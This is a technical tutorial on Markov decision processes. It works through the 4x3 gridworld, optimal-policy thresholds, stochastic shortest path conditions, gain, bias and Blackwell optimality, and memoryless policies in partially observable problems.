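An agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts at the bottom left, in square (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. A wall fills (2,2). The agent can choose Up, Down, Left or Right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8, and in each of the two directions at right angles to it with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Square (4,3) is an exit with a reward of +1, and (4,2), just below it, is an exit with a reward of −1. The agent receives a reward of −0.04 for each step it spends in any other square.

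Because of the slips, a fixed list of moves does badly. The list "Up, Up, Right, Right, Right" leads to the good exit with a probability of only 0.33. The optimal policy goes up the left side and then right along the top, even from (3,1), where a shorter route passes the bad exit. Its utilities are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | +1 |
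| Row 2 | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | −1 |
| Row 1 | 0.705 | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

We can check the choice in (3,1) by averaging the utilities of the squares where the agent may end up:

Left: 0.8 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.611 = 0.651

Up: 0.8 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.388 = 0.632

Down gives 0.593 and Right gives 0.438, so Left is best. Subtracting 0.04 for the current step gives 0.611, as in the table.

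Hahsler attaches the rewards to moves and applies no step penalty to the move into an exit. All nine utilities are then 0.04 higher, and the optimal policy is the same. His program needs 58 updates. The usual stopping test compares the latest change with ε(1 − γ)/γ, which is zero at γ = 1, so the program runs until the utilities stop changing.

Hahsler also tries a policy that goes up to the top row and then right. In his simulations, its utility is only about 0.03 lower than the optimal policy's from the start, but 1.29 lower from (4,1), where going up leads straight into the bad exit.

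### Where one optimal policy replaces another

Let r be the reward for a step on an ordinary square, so far −0.04. For a policy that always reaches an exit,

U^π(s) = X(s) + r N(s),

where N(s) is the expected number of steps on ordinary squares and X(s) is the expected reward at the exit. Neither depends on r, so the utility of each square is a straight line in r. An exercise for *Making Complex Decisions* gives this as a hint for finding every r at which the optimal policy changes.

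If the agent goes Left in (3,1), it takes the long way round, which averages 8.42 steps and ends at the bad exit 2.6% of the time. If it goes Up instead, it averages 4.13 steps but ends at the bad exit 12.2% of the time. The utility of (3,1) is therefore 0.948 + 8.42r for Left and 0.756 + 4.13r for Up.

| Step reward r | Always Left in (3,1) | Always Up in (3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.696 | 0.632 |
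| −0.04 | 0.611 | 0.591 |
| −0.0448 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| −0.06 | 0.443 | 0.508 |

At r = −0.04, always going Up from (3,1) lowers that state's utility by 0.021. This is slightly more than the 0.019 difference between the two scores above, because the agent sometimes returns to (3,1) and goes Up again.

At r = −0.0448, the two policies also give the same utility in every other square. Both give 0.346 in (4,1), and their utilities in the other seven squares are equal for any r because the agent never reaches (3,1) from there.

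This happens at every such threshold. Suppose that π is best from every square when r is just above the threshold and π′ when r is just below it, and that both policies always reach an exit. In each square, the line for π is at least as high as the line for π′ just above the threshold and no higher just below it. The lines are continuous, so they meet at the threshold. Both policies are therefore best from every square there and have the same utilities.

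Russell and Norvig show the optimal policies for four ranges of r and mention six others. Solving the linear equations for each policy in turn gives the following negative thresholds. The last column is the square's utility at the threshold, which is the same under both policies.

| r | Square | Action above | Action below | Shared utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0221 | (4,1) | Down | Left | 0.550 |
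| −0.0274 | (3,2) | Left | Up | 0.690 |
| −0.0448 | (3,1) | Left | Up | 0.571 |
| −0.0850 | (2,1) | Left | Right | 0.298 |
| −0.4526 | (4,1) | Left | Up | −1.503 |
| −0.7311 | (1,1) | Up | Right | −3.697 |
| −1.5643 | (3,1) | Up | Right | −4.876 |
| −1.6497 | (3,2) | Up | Right | −3.088 |

When the step reward is above −0.0221, the penalty for each step is so small that the agent takes no risks. In (4,1) it pushes against the bottom edge until it slips left. It takes 20.3 steps on average to finish from there, but it never ends up at the bad exit. When the step reward is below −1.6497, the penalty is so large that the agent takes the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one.

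The book prints −0.4278 and −1.6284 where the table has −0.4526 and −1.6497. We can check the first difference at r = −0.44, which lies between the two figures. In (4,1), going Left is better than going Up as long as (3,1) is worth more than −1. At this r, (3,1) is worth −0.95, so the agent should still go Left.

The optimal policy changes once more at r = 0, because with positive step rewards the agent prefers never to leave. The two policies disagree at this threshold, where a policy that always reaches the good exit has utility 1 and a policy that avoids both exits has utility 0. The utility of avoiding the exits is minus infinity for negative r, 0 at r = 0 and infinite for positive r, so it is not a straight line in r.

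### When staying looks as good as stopping

A smaller problem shows what goes wrong at r = 0. In a single state, the agent can "stay", which pays 0, or "stop", which pays 1 and ends the problem. The true utility is 1. The Bellman equation is

U = max(U, 1),

and every number from 1 up solves it. If we guess that the state is worth 50, the equation confirms the guess, because staying leads to a state worth 50. With discounting, false solutions of this kind need infinitely many states and unbounded utilities.

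Knowing the true utility doesn't help the agent choose either. At U = 1, staying and stopping both score 1, so staying forever is a greedy policy, but it earns 0. Staying has no shortfall, but without discounting, the leftover term in the shortfall argument remains 1 forever and accounts for the entire loss.

An agent that stops with probability p on each step has a utility of 1 if p is above 0, and a utility of 0 if p = 0. So a sequence of optimal policies can converge to a policy whose utility is 0.

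Policies that are best from every state still agree on the utility of every state, since the two-line argument doesn't use discounting. In this problem that utility is 1, but the Bellman equation no longer rules out 50.

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) studies this example with costs instead of rewards. Repeated Bellman updates take any guess below 1 to 1, but a guess above 1 never changes. Howard's method can also fail. If it doesn't keep the current action when there is a tie, it may alternate forever between stopping and staying.

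Howard's method can even return the wrong policy. Suppose stopping gives a reward of −1, so staying forever is best and the true utility is 0. The equation is now U = max(U, −1). The policy of stopping has a utility of −1, which solves the equation, so the method finds nothing to improve. With discounting, a policy whose utility solves the equation must be optimal, but here stopping is worse than staying.

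The grid with r = 0 has the same defect. Setting the utility of all nine ordinary squares to any number c of at least 1 solves the Bellman equation. Every ordinary square has a move that cannot lead to an exit. This move scores c, and any move that may lead to an exit scores at most c.

### Policies that are sure to finish

A memoryless policy is *proper* if, from every state, the agent reaches the end with probability 1, and *improper* otherwise. One of the random policies in Hahsler's notes is improper. From the start, the agent wanders among four squares at the upper left and lower left of the grid and never reaches an exit. The policy's utility from the start is minus infinity, but it scored −4 in all 1,000 simulated runs because the program stops each run after 100 moves.

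Problems in which the agent has to reach an end state at the lowest expected cost are called *stochastic shortest path problems*. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give two conditions under which the theory works almost as well as it does with discounting. With finitely many states and actions, and an end state where nothing more happens, they require that

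- at least one policy is proper, and
- every improper policy has a utility of minus infinity from at least one state.

On a road map, these conditions mean that every place has a route to the destination and every loop has a positive length. The grid meets both conditions whenever r is negative, because an agent that might never leave has an expected total reward of minus infinity from some square. The stay/stop problem fails the second condition, because staying forever gives a total reward of zero.

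Under these conditions, the true utility is the only solution of the Bellman equation with the utility of the end state set to 0. Repeated Bellman updates converge to it from any initial guess. At least one proper policy is optimal from every state at once, and a memoryless policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy for the true utility.

The uniqueness proof starts with any solution U and a greedy policy π for it. For every n, U(s) equals the expected total of the first n rewards under π plus the expected value of U at the state reached after n steps. The second term is bounded because there are finitely many states. If π were improper, the expected total reward from some state would fall to minus infinity as n grows, but U(s) is finite, so π must be proper. The probability that the agent has not yet exited after n steps therefore goes to zero, and so does the second term, which leaves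 U = U^π.

Now let U′ be another solution, with greedy policy π′. Suppose an agent starts in s, follows π′ for n steps, and then receives U of the state it reaches as a final reward. Its expected total reward is at most U(s), because U solves the Bellman equation. As n grows, this total approaches U^π′(s), which is U′(s). Hence U′ ≤ U in every state. Swapping the two solutions gives U ≤ U′, so they are equal.

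This proof doesn't rely on the Bellman operator being a contraction, and here it may not be one. In an example from the paper, the agent gets a reward of −1 for staying or −2 for leaving, so an update replaces U with max(U − 1, −2). Guesses of 10 and 5 become 9 and 4, then 8 and 3, still 5 apart. Both guesses still reach the true utility of −2, the first after 12 updates and the second after 7.

If every policy is proper, the operator is a contraction when we measure the gap in each state s by its ratio to w(s), the longest expected time to the end from s under any policy. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace this result to A. J. Hoffman. Any action in s takes one step, so the expected value of w at the next state is at most w(s) − 1. If every gap is at most d times w, the gap in s after an update is therefore at most d(w(s) − 1). Each update multiplies the largest of these ratios by at most 1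 − 1/w_max, where w_max is the largest value of w, and this factor plays the role of γ.

Howard's method also works under the two conditions if it starts from a proper policy, since all later policies are then proper too. Starting from an improper policy can make the first step impossible. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works through a textbook problem in which state 1 costs 1 per step and state 2 costs 2. In either state, action b ends the task with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, while action a moves it to the other state with probability 0.8. An agent that always chooses a never finishes. Its utilities u₁ and u₂ would have to satisfy

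u₁ = −1 + 0.2u₁ + 0.8u₂ and u₂ = −2 + 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂.

Adding the two equations gives 0 = −3, so they have no solution. The best policy chooses a in state 2, to get to the cheaper state, and b in state 1. Its utilities are −10 in state 1 and −12.5 in state 2. (Busa gives −15 for state 2, but that number doesn't satisfy the equation for the state.)

Eaton and Zadeh introduced proper policies while studying how to intercept a randomly moving target as quickly as possible. They called this a problem of pursuit, and others later called it the first passage problem or transient programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added a fourth name. Their main advance was allowing both positive and negative costs in the same problem.

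### Weaker conditions

Bertsekas and Yu drop the requirement that improper policies have utilities of −∞. They assume only that some policy is proper and that the true utility is finite in every state. Let Û(s) be the least upper bound on the utilities of proper policies from s. They prove that Û solves the Bellman equation and that updates converge to Û from any guess that is at most Û(s) in every state s.

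Û is also the smallest solution. If U is any solution, and an agent starts in state s, follows a proper policy for n steps and then receives the value of U at the state it has reached, its expected total is at most U(s). As n grows, this total approaches the proper policy's utility, so no proper policy has a higher utility than U in any state. In the stay/stop problem, the solutions are all the numbers from 1 up, and Û is 1.

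To prove their result, Bertsekas and Yu subtract a small amount δ from the reward for every step. Every improper policy then has a utility of minus infinity from some state, so the stronger conditions hold and the equation has one solution. As δ shrinks to zero, this solution converges to Û. In the grid, this means letting r rise to 0 from below. The agent takes no risks once r is above −0.0221, and as r approaches 0, the utility of every ordinary square rises to 1, the smallest of the constant solutions at r = 0.

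If a proper policy is best from every state, Û is the true utility. But an improper policy can be better than every proper one. For example, if stopping gives a reward of −1 and staying gives 0, Û is −1 but the true utility is 0. Updates from any guess below −1 then lead to −1. Bertsekas and Yu show that Û cannot differ from the true utility in this way if Û is at least 0 in every state. A search for a valuable object meets this condition if each attempt has a negative reward and giving up has a reward of 0.

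The true utility may not even solve the Bellman equation. In another example from Bertsekas and Yu, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two endless loops. The running total of rewards goes −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on in one loop, and 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on in the other. Neither total settles, so they use the lowest value it keeps returning to, which makes each loop worth −1. But the expected total from the starting state is 0 at every step, so that state is worth 0, whereas the Bellman equation would give it the average of the two loops, −1. Adding a worse way out of each state creates a proper policy without changing the true utilities, so the assumptions hold and the equation still fails.

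*Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) replaces proper policies with "regular" ones, a broader notion for problems where the equation and the algorithms don't work as usual. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) covers problems with infinitely many states. When no reward is positive, the true utility is the equation's largest solution in a suitable class of functions, and the best utility of proper policies is the smallest.

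The equation can also have more than one solution when the agent has infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent chooses a number u above 0 and up to 1, receives u, and finishes with probability u. Every memoryless policy is proper and has a value of exactly 1, but Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that every number from 1 up solves the equation. For any guess above 1, a smaller u always scores higher, and the scores approach the guess without reaching it as u approaches 0.

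In the "blackmailer's problem", the agent demands u at each step, and the game then ends with probability u². Always demanding the same u has an expected total of u/u² = 1/u, so smaller demands are worth more and no memoryless policy is best. But an agent that remembers how many demands it has made can demand 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Its expected total is infinite, which no memoryless policy achieves, because with probability 1/2 the game never ends and the demands add up without limit. With bounded rewards and discounting, memory has no such advantage, because if any policy is optimal, some memoryless policy is too.

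Including the limiting action doesn't always guarantee a best policy. In an example from Bertsekas and Yu, the agent chooses u from 0 to 1. On each attempt it receives a reward of −u and, with probability √u, moves to a state where it receives 1 and finishes. For u > 0, it needs 1/√u attempts on average, so its utility is 1 − √u. This approaches 1 as u shrinks, but at u = 0 the agent never moves and earns 0. With discounting, a best policy would be guaranteed because the set of actions is compact and the rewards and probabilities are continuous.

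### Positive step rewards

If r is positive in the grid, the agent gains by staying forever, and it can avoid both exits with certainty. It has to go Left in (3,3) and (3,2) and Down in (4,1), so that no slip leads to an exit. In the other six squares, any of the four actions works, which makes 4^6 = 4,096 deterministic policies. Busa writes out the transition probabilities for one of them. From each of the nine ordinary squares, the probabilities of moving to ordinary squares add up to 1, so the agent never exits.

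These policies all have infinite utility in every square, so they agree, but the Bellman equation has no finite solution. If it had one, a safe move from the square with the lowest utility would be worth r plus an average of utilities at least as high as that square's. The lowest utility would then have to exceed itself by at least r, which is impossible.

Infinite utility is also too easy to achieve. Suppose the agent goes Right in (3,3), Down in (3,2) and Left everywhere else. From (3,3), it leaves the grid about 90% of the time. Otherwise it ends up in the left column and stays there forever. Its expected utility is still infinite, so by this standard the policy is as good as one that never leaves, although average reward per step can distinguish them.

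Discounting makes the utilities finite again, but it can change which policy is best. With r = 0.04 and γ = 0.9, staying forever has a utility of 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, so an agent in (3,3) does better by heading for the good exit. With γ = 0.99, staying forever has a utility of 4, which is more than either exit gives.

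## A task without end, judged by average reward

Some tasks have neither a deadline nor a natural discount factor. Van Roy gives the example of a robot that mops a corridor of five cells, where each cell has a 10% chance of a new spill on every step. One can judge the robot by the average number of spills per step. Policies that achieve the best average from every state have the same average from each state, by the same two-line argument as before. However, their discounted utilities can differ at every discount factor.

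### Gain and bias

The *gain* of a policy from state s is its long-run average reward,

g^π(s) = lim E[R_0 + R_1 + … + R_(T−1)] / T,

as the number of steps T grows. With finitely many states, the limit exists for every memoryless policy, though not for every policy with memory.

A finite number of rewards doesn't affect the gain. A bonus of 1,000,000 on the first step adds 1,000,000/T to the average over T steps, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Even infinitely many losses have no effect if they become rare enough. An agent that loses 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has lost 20 after a million steps, or 0.00002 per step. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe the gain as a measure of steady-state behaviour alone.

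The *bias* of a policy from s, written h^π(s), is the expected total by which its rewards from s exceed the gain. The two-state problem shows how bias differs from gain if the reward for collecting is changed from 3 to 2. Starting from A, work/collect then earns 1 on every step and invest/collect earns 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, so both have a gain of 1.

For work/collect, the bias from A is 0 because every reward equals the average. The bias from B is 1 because the first reward is 1 above the average and the rest equal it.

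Under invest/collect, the rewards from A alternate between 1 below and 1 above the average. The running total of these differences goes −1, 0, −1, 0 and never settles. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines the bias as the long-run average of this running total, which is −1/2 here. From B, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, so the bias is 1/2.

| Policy | Gain from A | Gain from B | Bias in A | Bias in B |
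|---|---|---|---|---|
| work/collect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| invest/collect | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| work/wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| invest/wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Work/collect and invest/collect both have the highest gain from both states, but their biases differ by 1/2. An agent that chooses randomly between work and invest in A and always collects in B also has a gain of 1. Its bias in A can be anything from −1/2 to 0, depending on the probability of each choice.

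### What happens as γ approaches 1

For a memoryless policy, gain and bias are the first two terms of the discounted utility when γ is close to 1:

U^π(s) = g^π(s)/(1 − γ) + h^π(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

In the modified problem, work/collect is worth 1/(1 − γ) from A and invest/collect is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²), a difference of 1/(1 + γ). From B, the difference is γ/(1 + γ).

| γ | Work/collect from A | Invest/collect from A | Gap in A | Gap in B |
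|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.474 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.497 | 0.503 | 0.497 |

Both gaps approach 1/2, the difference in bias. They become negligible relative to the utilities, but they don't disappear. An agent that invests always receives its reward a step later than one that works, so on average it is half a unit behind, however long the task goes on.

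### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

A policy is *gain-optimal* if it has the highest gain from every state. It is *bias-optimal* if it also has the highest bias from every state among policies with the highest gain there. The order matters because a policy can have a higher bias but a lower gain than another. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is best from every state whenever the discount factor is above some threshold less than 1. In the modified problem, only work/collect is bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal.

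Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy, and that this policy can be deterministic and memoryless. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof. The utilities of a memoryless policy solve linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on γ, so each utility is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' utilities in a state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many points. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so beyond some γ̄ below 1 no two of them change order in any state. A policy that is best from every state at one discount factor above γ̄ is then best at every discount factor above γ̄.

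*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, by the same reasoning, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with one optimal policy. The original two-state problem has two such intervals, which meet at γ = 1/2, where their policies tie. The same policy can be optimal on several separate intervals. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct problems with only two policies, where the optimal policy alternates between them over as many intervals as one likes.

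A Blackwell-optimal policy is also gain-optimal and bias-optimal. If another policy had a higher gain from some state, the term g/(1 − γ) would give it a higher discounted value there for γ close enough to 1. If it had the same gain and a higher bias, its discounted value would be higher once γ was close enough to 1 to make the remainder small. So Blackwell's theorem also implies that gain-optimal and bias-optimal policies exist.

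Any two Blackwell-optimal policies have the same expected reward at every step from every state, as well as the same gain and bias. A policy's utility is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. The two policies have equal utilities for all γ close enough to 1, and two such series that are equal on an interval must have the same coefficients. Their utilities are therefore equal at every discount factor, including those at which neither policy is optimal.

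| Memoryless policies that are | share | and differ in discounted utility, near γ = 1, by |
|---|---|---|
| gain-optimal | gain | about the difference in bias |
| bias-optimal | gain and bias | an amount that vanishes |
| Blackwell-optimal | expected reward at every step | nothing |

A bias-optimal policy need not be Blackwell-optimal. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or move to another state and take it one step later, and all later rewards are 0. Both choices have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, so both are bias-optimal. Their discounted utilities are 1 and γ, so only the first is Blackwell-optimal.

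Arthur Veinott compared further terms of the expansion in turn to separate such policies. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) reports that n terms are always enough when there are n states. Gain and bias are therefore enough when there are two states. The example with a delayed reward has three states, counting the one in which nothing happens, and needs a third term.

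### Two Bellman equations instead of one

The Bellman equation for average reward comes in two parts:

g(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′),

h(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) − g(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ],

where the second maximum covers only the actions that attain the first. In the modified problem, the solutions with g = 1 have h(A) = c and h(B) = c + 1 for any number c. The equations determine the gain but leave a constant in the bias undetermined.

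A policy can attain the maximum in the second equation without being bias-optimal, although Van Roy's notes state that any policy that attains it is both gain-optimal and bias-optimal. Invest/collect is a counterexample. With h = (0, 1), working in A scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and investing scores 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, so both attain the maximum, yet invest/collect has the lower bias.

The difference comes from the undetermined constant. The bias of a policy that attains both maxima is h minus the long-run average of h along the policy's own path. Work/collect ends up in A, where h = 0, so its biases are 0 in A and 1 in B. Invest/collect spends equal time in A and B, so its average is 1/2 and its biases are −1/2 and 1/2. Among tied policies, the bias-optimal ones are therefore those with the lowest long-run average of h, and finding them requires a third equation.

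### When some states can't be reached from others

If the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy, the highest gain is the same everywhere, because the rewards received on the way to the best part of the problem don't affect the average. Every action then attains the first maximum. Otherwise, the highest gain can depend on the state, and the first equation is needed to rule out some actions.

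Suppose that going left from the start gives a reward of 10 and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while going right gives no reward and leads to a state that gives 2 at every step forever. The agent can't go back. Left has a gain of 1 and a bias of 9, and right has a gain of 2 and a bias of −2. The first equation rules out left. Without it, left would look better in the second equation because of its large immediate reward. A discounting agent also prefers left when γ is below 10/11. Blackwell's theorem covers this problem too, because it holds regardless of which states the agent can reach.

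Even when every state can be reached from every other, a particular policy may never move between some of them. Work/wait, for example, stays in whichever state it starts in. Many results for average reward exclude such policies. Belomestny and colleagues assume that every policy has a unique long-run distribution over states and approaches it at a geometric rate. The modified problem fails both conditions, since work/wait has two separate long-run distributions and invest/collect alternates between states forever. For a large problem, even checking whether every policy has just one set of states that it keeps returning to can be hard. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that this check is NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is known.

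The distinction also affects which policies one can combine. Ortner (2005) proves in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* that if every policy leads from each state to all others, a policy that takes each state's action from any gain-optimal policy is also gain-optimal. An algorithm that keeps switching irregularly between optimal policies then still earns the optimal average reward.

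Ortner also gives a counterexample without that condition. In each of two states, the agent can stay and earn 1, or move, which earns nothing and leads to either state with probability 1/2. A policy that stays in one state and moves in the other has a gain of 1, since it soon settles in the state where it stays. Combining the "move" actions of the two such policies gives a policy that always moves and has a gain of 0, even though moving once doesn't lower the gain. But with discounting, policies that are best from every state can always be combined.

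### How close to 1 is close enough?

One way to find a Blackwell-optimal policy is to solve the discounted problem with a large enough γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the smallest such threshold the *Blackwell discount factor*. For any γ above it, every policy that is best from every state in the discounted problem is Blackwell-optimal.

Even when γ exceeds the point from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal may tie with it. In one example, the agent chooses once among three actions, which are worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is optimal for every γ from 1/2 on, but at γ = 3/4 the third is also worth exactly 1. An algorithm run at 3/4 may therefore return the third action, which is worse than the first at every other discount factor above 1/2. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

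The threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1. Let collecting in B give a reward of 2 + θ. An agent that invests gives up 1 now to get an extra 1 + θ a step later, which is worthwhile if γ is above 1/(1 + θ), or equivalently if the interest rate is below θ. At θ = 0.001 the threshold is about 0.999, and it approaches 1 as θ shrinks. At θ = 0 it drops to 0, because work/collect is then best at every γ. Limiting the size of the rewards is therefore not enough to keep the threshold away from 1. The bounds below assume whole-number rewards of size at most W and transition probabilities that are fractions with a common denominator M.

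Under these assumptions, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that with n states any interest rate below

1 / (4 W M^(n−1) C)

is low enough, where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounded down. Earlier proofs compared every pair of policies. Theirs compares only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials and a better bound. With the original reward of 3 in the two-state problem, n = 2, W = 3 and M = 1, and the bounds have improved as follows.

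| Source | Discount factor that is guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 0.0000000015 |
| Gaubert and colleagues | above 0.998 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | above 0.973 |
| True threshold | above 0.5 |

In larger problems with chance, the required discount factor can be extremely close to 1, and better proofs can't change that. Allamigeon and colleagues describe an agent that can stay put for a reward of 0 or gamble for a reward of 1. Each gamble may start a chain of unlikely events that ends in a trap, where the reward is −1 on every step forever. With ten states and a probability of 1/10 for each link, a gamble leads straight to the trap with probability one in a billion. An agent that always gambles eventually reaches the trap, so its gain is −1, compared with 0 for staying put. But a discounting agent stops gambling only when its interest rate is below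 about one in a billion, so it still gambles at γ = 0.999999.

Gain-optimality alone can allow a much higher interest rate than Blackwell optimality. With 100 states, no randomness and rewards between −1 and 1, the bounds from Allamigeon and colleagues allow a rate of about 1.5 × 10^(−6) for gain-optimality and 6 × 10^(−8) for bias-optimality. Their general bound for Blackwell optimality is about 10^(−30), although they also prove one that shrinks more slowly in large problems without randomness. For problems with randomness, Gaubert and colleagues had bounded the gain and bias thresholds only when every policy has a single set of states that it keeps returning to. Allamigeon and colleagues remove that condition.

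Methods whose running time grows with 1/(1 − γ) can be very slow at such discount factors. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming still takes polynomial time, because the number of digits needed to write γ grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Another method works through the nested equations without choosing γ, solving 3(n + 1) linear programs for n states.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to training language models to give correct answers with less reasoning. Without discounting, a short and a long line of reasoning score the same if they are equally likely to succeed. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the short one scores higher. If γ is too low, a hasty answer can score higher than a more reliable one. For example, when γ is below 0.9, an answer that is right with probability 0.9 beats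 an answer that is sure to be right but comes one step later. A Blackwell-optimal policy first maximises the probability of success, then keeps reasoning short. The paper proves that such policies exist within restricted, finite classes of policies.

### Learning the best policy from data

Ties become a serious problem if the agent has to estimate the rewards. Suppose collecting gives an average reward of 2 + θ, with random noise, and the true θ is 0. If the estimate of θ is slightly too high, invest/collect seems to have the higher gain, and if it is slightly too low, work/collect does. An agent that simply solves the estimated problem may keep switching between the two policies, although only work/collect is bias-optimal.

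Boone and Tuynman solve this with the algorithm HOPE. It tries actions at random, estimates the problem, and treats two actions as tied if their estimated scores differ by less than t^(−1/4) after t steps. It then compares tied actions by bias and, if necessary, by later terms. In the modified problem, the agent has collected about 2,500 times after 10,000 steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent's estimate of the reward is typically off by 0.02, well within the tolerance of 0.1, so it recognises the tie. The tolerance also shrinks to zero, so the agent eventually detects any real difference. The probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy goes to zero, whether the aim is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality. The result requires finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from every other.

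Deciding when to stop is harder. Boone and Tuynman call a policy *Bellman-optimal* if its own gain and bias solve the two equations above. They prove that an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps, with a guaranteed bound on its probability of error, exactly when the problem has only one such policy. The modified problem has two, work/collect and invest/collect. If an algorithm stopped on this problem and recommended work/collect, it would very likely do the same if θ were tiny and positive, because the data would look almost identical. But work/collect would not be gain-optimal for that θ. An algorithm that recommended invest/collect would very likely make the same error if θ were tiny and negative.

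The condition is the same for all three kinds of optimality, so aiming only for the best gain doesn't help. With the original reward of 3, invest/collect is the only Bellman-optimal policy, and the agent can stop once its estimates are precise enough. Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for nearly optimal policies instead of exactly optimal ones. If θ is known to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, work/collect and invest/collect differ in gain by at most 0.005, so an agent that can accept that loss may stop with either.

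## States the agent cannot tell apart

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. Suppose instead that two states, L and R, look the same to it. In L, going right gives a reward of 1 and going left gives 0. In R, the rewards are swapped. Any action ends the problem.

A policy can depend only on what the agent sees, so here it is just the probability p of going right. The policy's utility is p from L and 1 − p from R. Always going right is best from L and always going left is best from R, so no policy is best from both.

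If the agent is equally likely to start in L or R, every policy earns p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. All policies are therefore optimal, yet any two with different values of p give different utilities to both states. In a fully observed problem, policies that are optimal for a starting distribution covering every state must agree on the utility of every state. But the proof of this relies on a policy that attains the true utility in all states, and no such policy exists here.

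### Choices that are tied together

The existence proof picks an action with the highest score in each state and combines these choices into one policy. That policy would go right in L and left in R, which the agent can't do because it can't tell the two states apart. The Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, a utility of 1 for each state, but no allowed policy attains both values.

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes the difference geometrically. When the agent sees the state, the set of policies is a product, so any choice in one state can go with any choice in another. States that look alike must have the same action probabilities. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of going right in L and in R, full observation allows the whole square, but only the diagonal remains when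 L and R look alike. The best policy is the corner (1, 0), which is not on the diagonal.

Having to take the same action in states that look alike does no harm if one action is best in all of them. If going right gave a reward of 1 in both L and R, always going right would be best from both.

### Policies without memory

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent sees only an *observation*, which may not identify the state. In such a process, a memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone.

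Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much such a policy can lose. In their example, two states look alike, and each has one good and one bad action. The good action pays R and leads to the other state, while the bad action costs R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that is good in one state is bad in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the utilities are:

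| Policy | From the better starting state | From the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Same action forever | −8 | −10 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between the actions | 10 | 8 |
| See the state and take the good action | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying R by a million multiplies every gap in utility by a million, so failing to distinguish just two states can lower the agent's utility by any amount. Randomising and memory both help when the agent cannot tell states apart, although neither can raise the highest achievable utility in a fully observed discounted problem.

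The true utility also stops solving the Bellman equation if only memoryless policies are allowed. If a policy takes the action that is good in the starting state with probability p, the utility from that state is 10(2p − 1)(1 − 1.8p), which has a maximum of about 0.03 at p ≈ 0.53. By symmetry, the maximum utility from the other state is also about 0.03, but the equation's only solution is 10 for both states.

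Assigning utilities to observations instead of hidden states does not guarantee that one policy is best for every observation. Singh and colleagues define the utility of an observation as the average utility of the hidden states behind it, weighted by how often the agent is in each one when it sees that observation. These weights depend on the policy, which affects where the agent goes. In one of their examples, the agent makes a choice only at the first observation. Making one of the actions more likely raises the utility of that observation but lowers the utility of a later one, so no policy is best for both.

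In a maze described by Montúfar and colleagues, a deterministic policy can fail completely. The agent senses only the walls around it, so cells 3 and 9 look the same, but it has to go east in one and west in the other to reach the reward. If it always goes the same way in both cells, it loops forever and earns nothing, so it should choose randomly between east and west.

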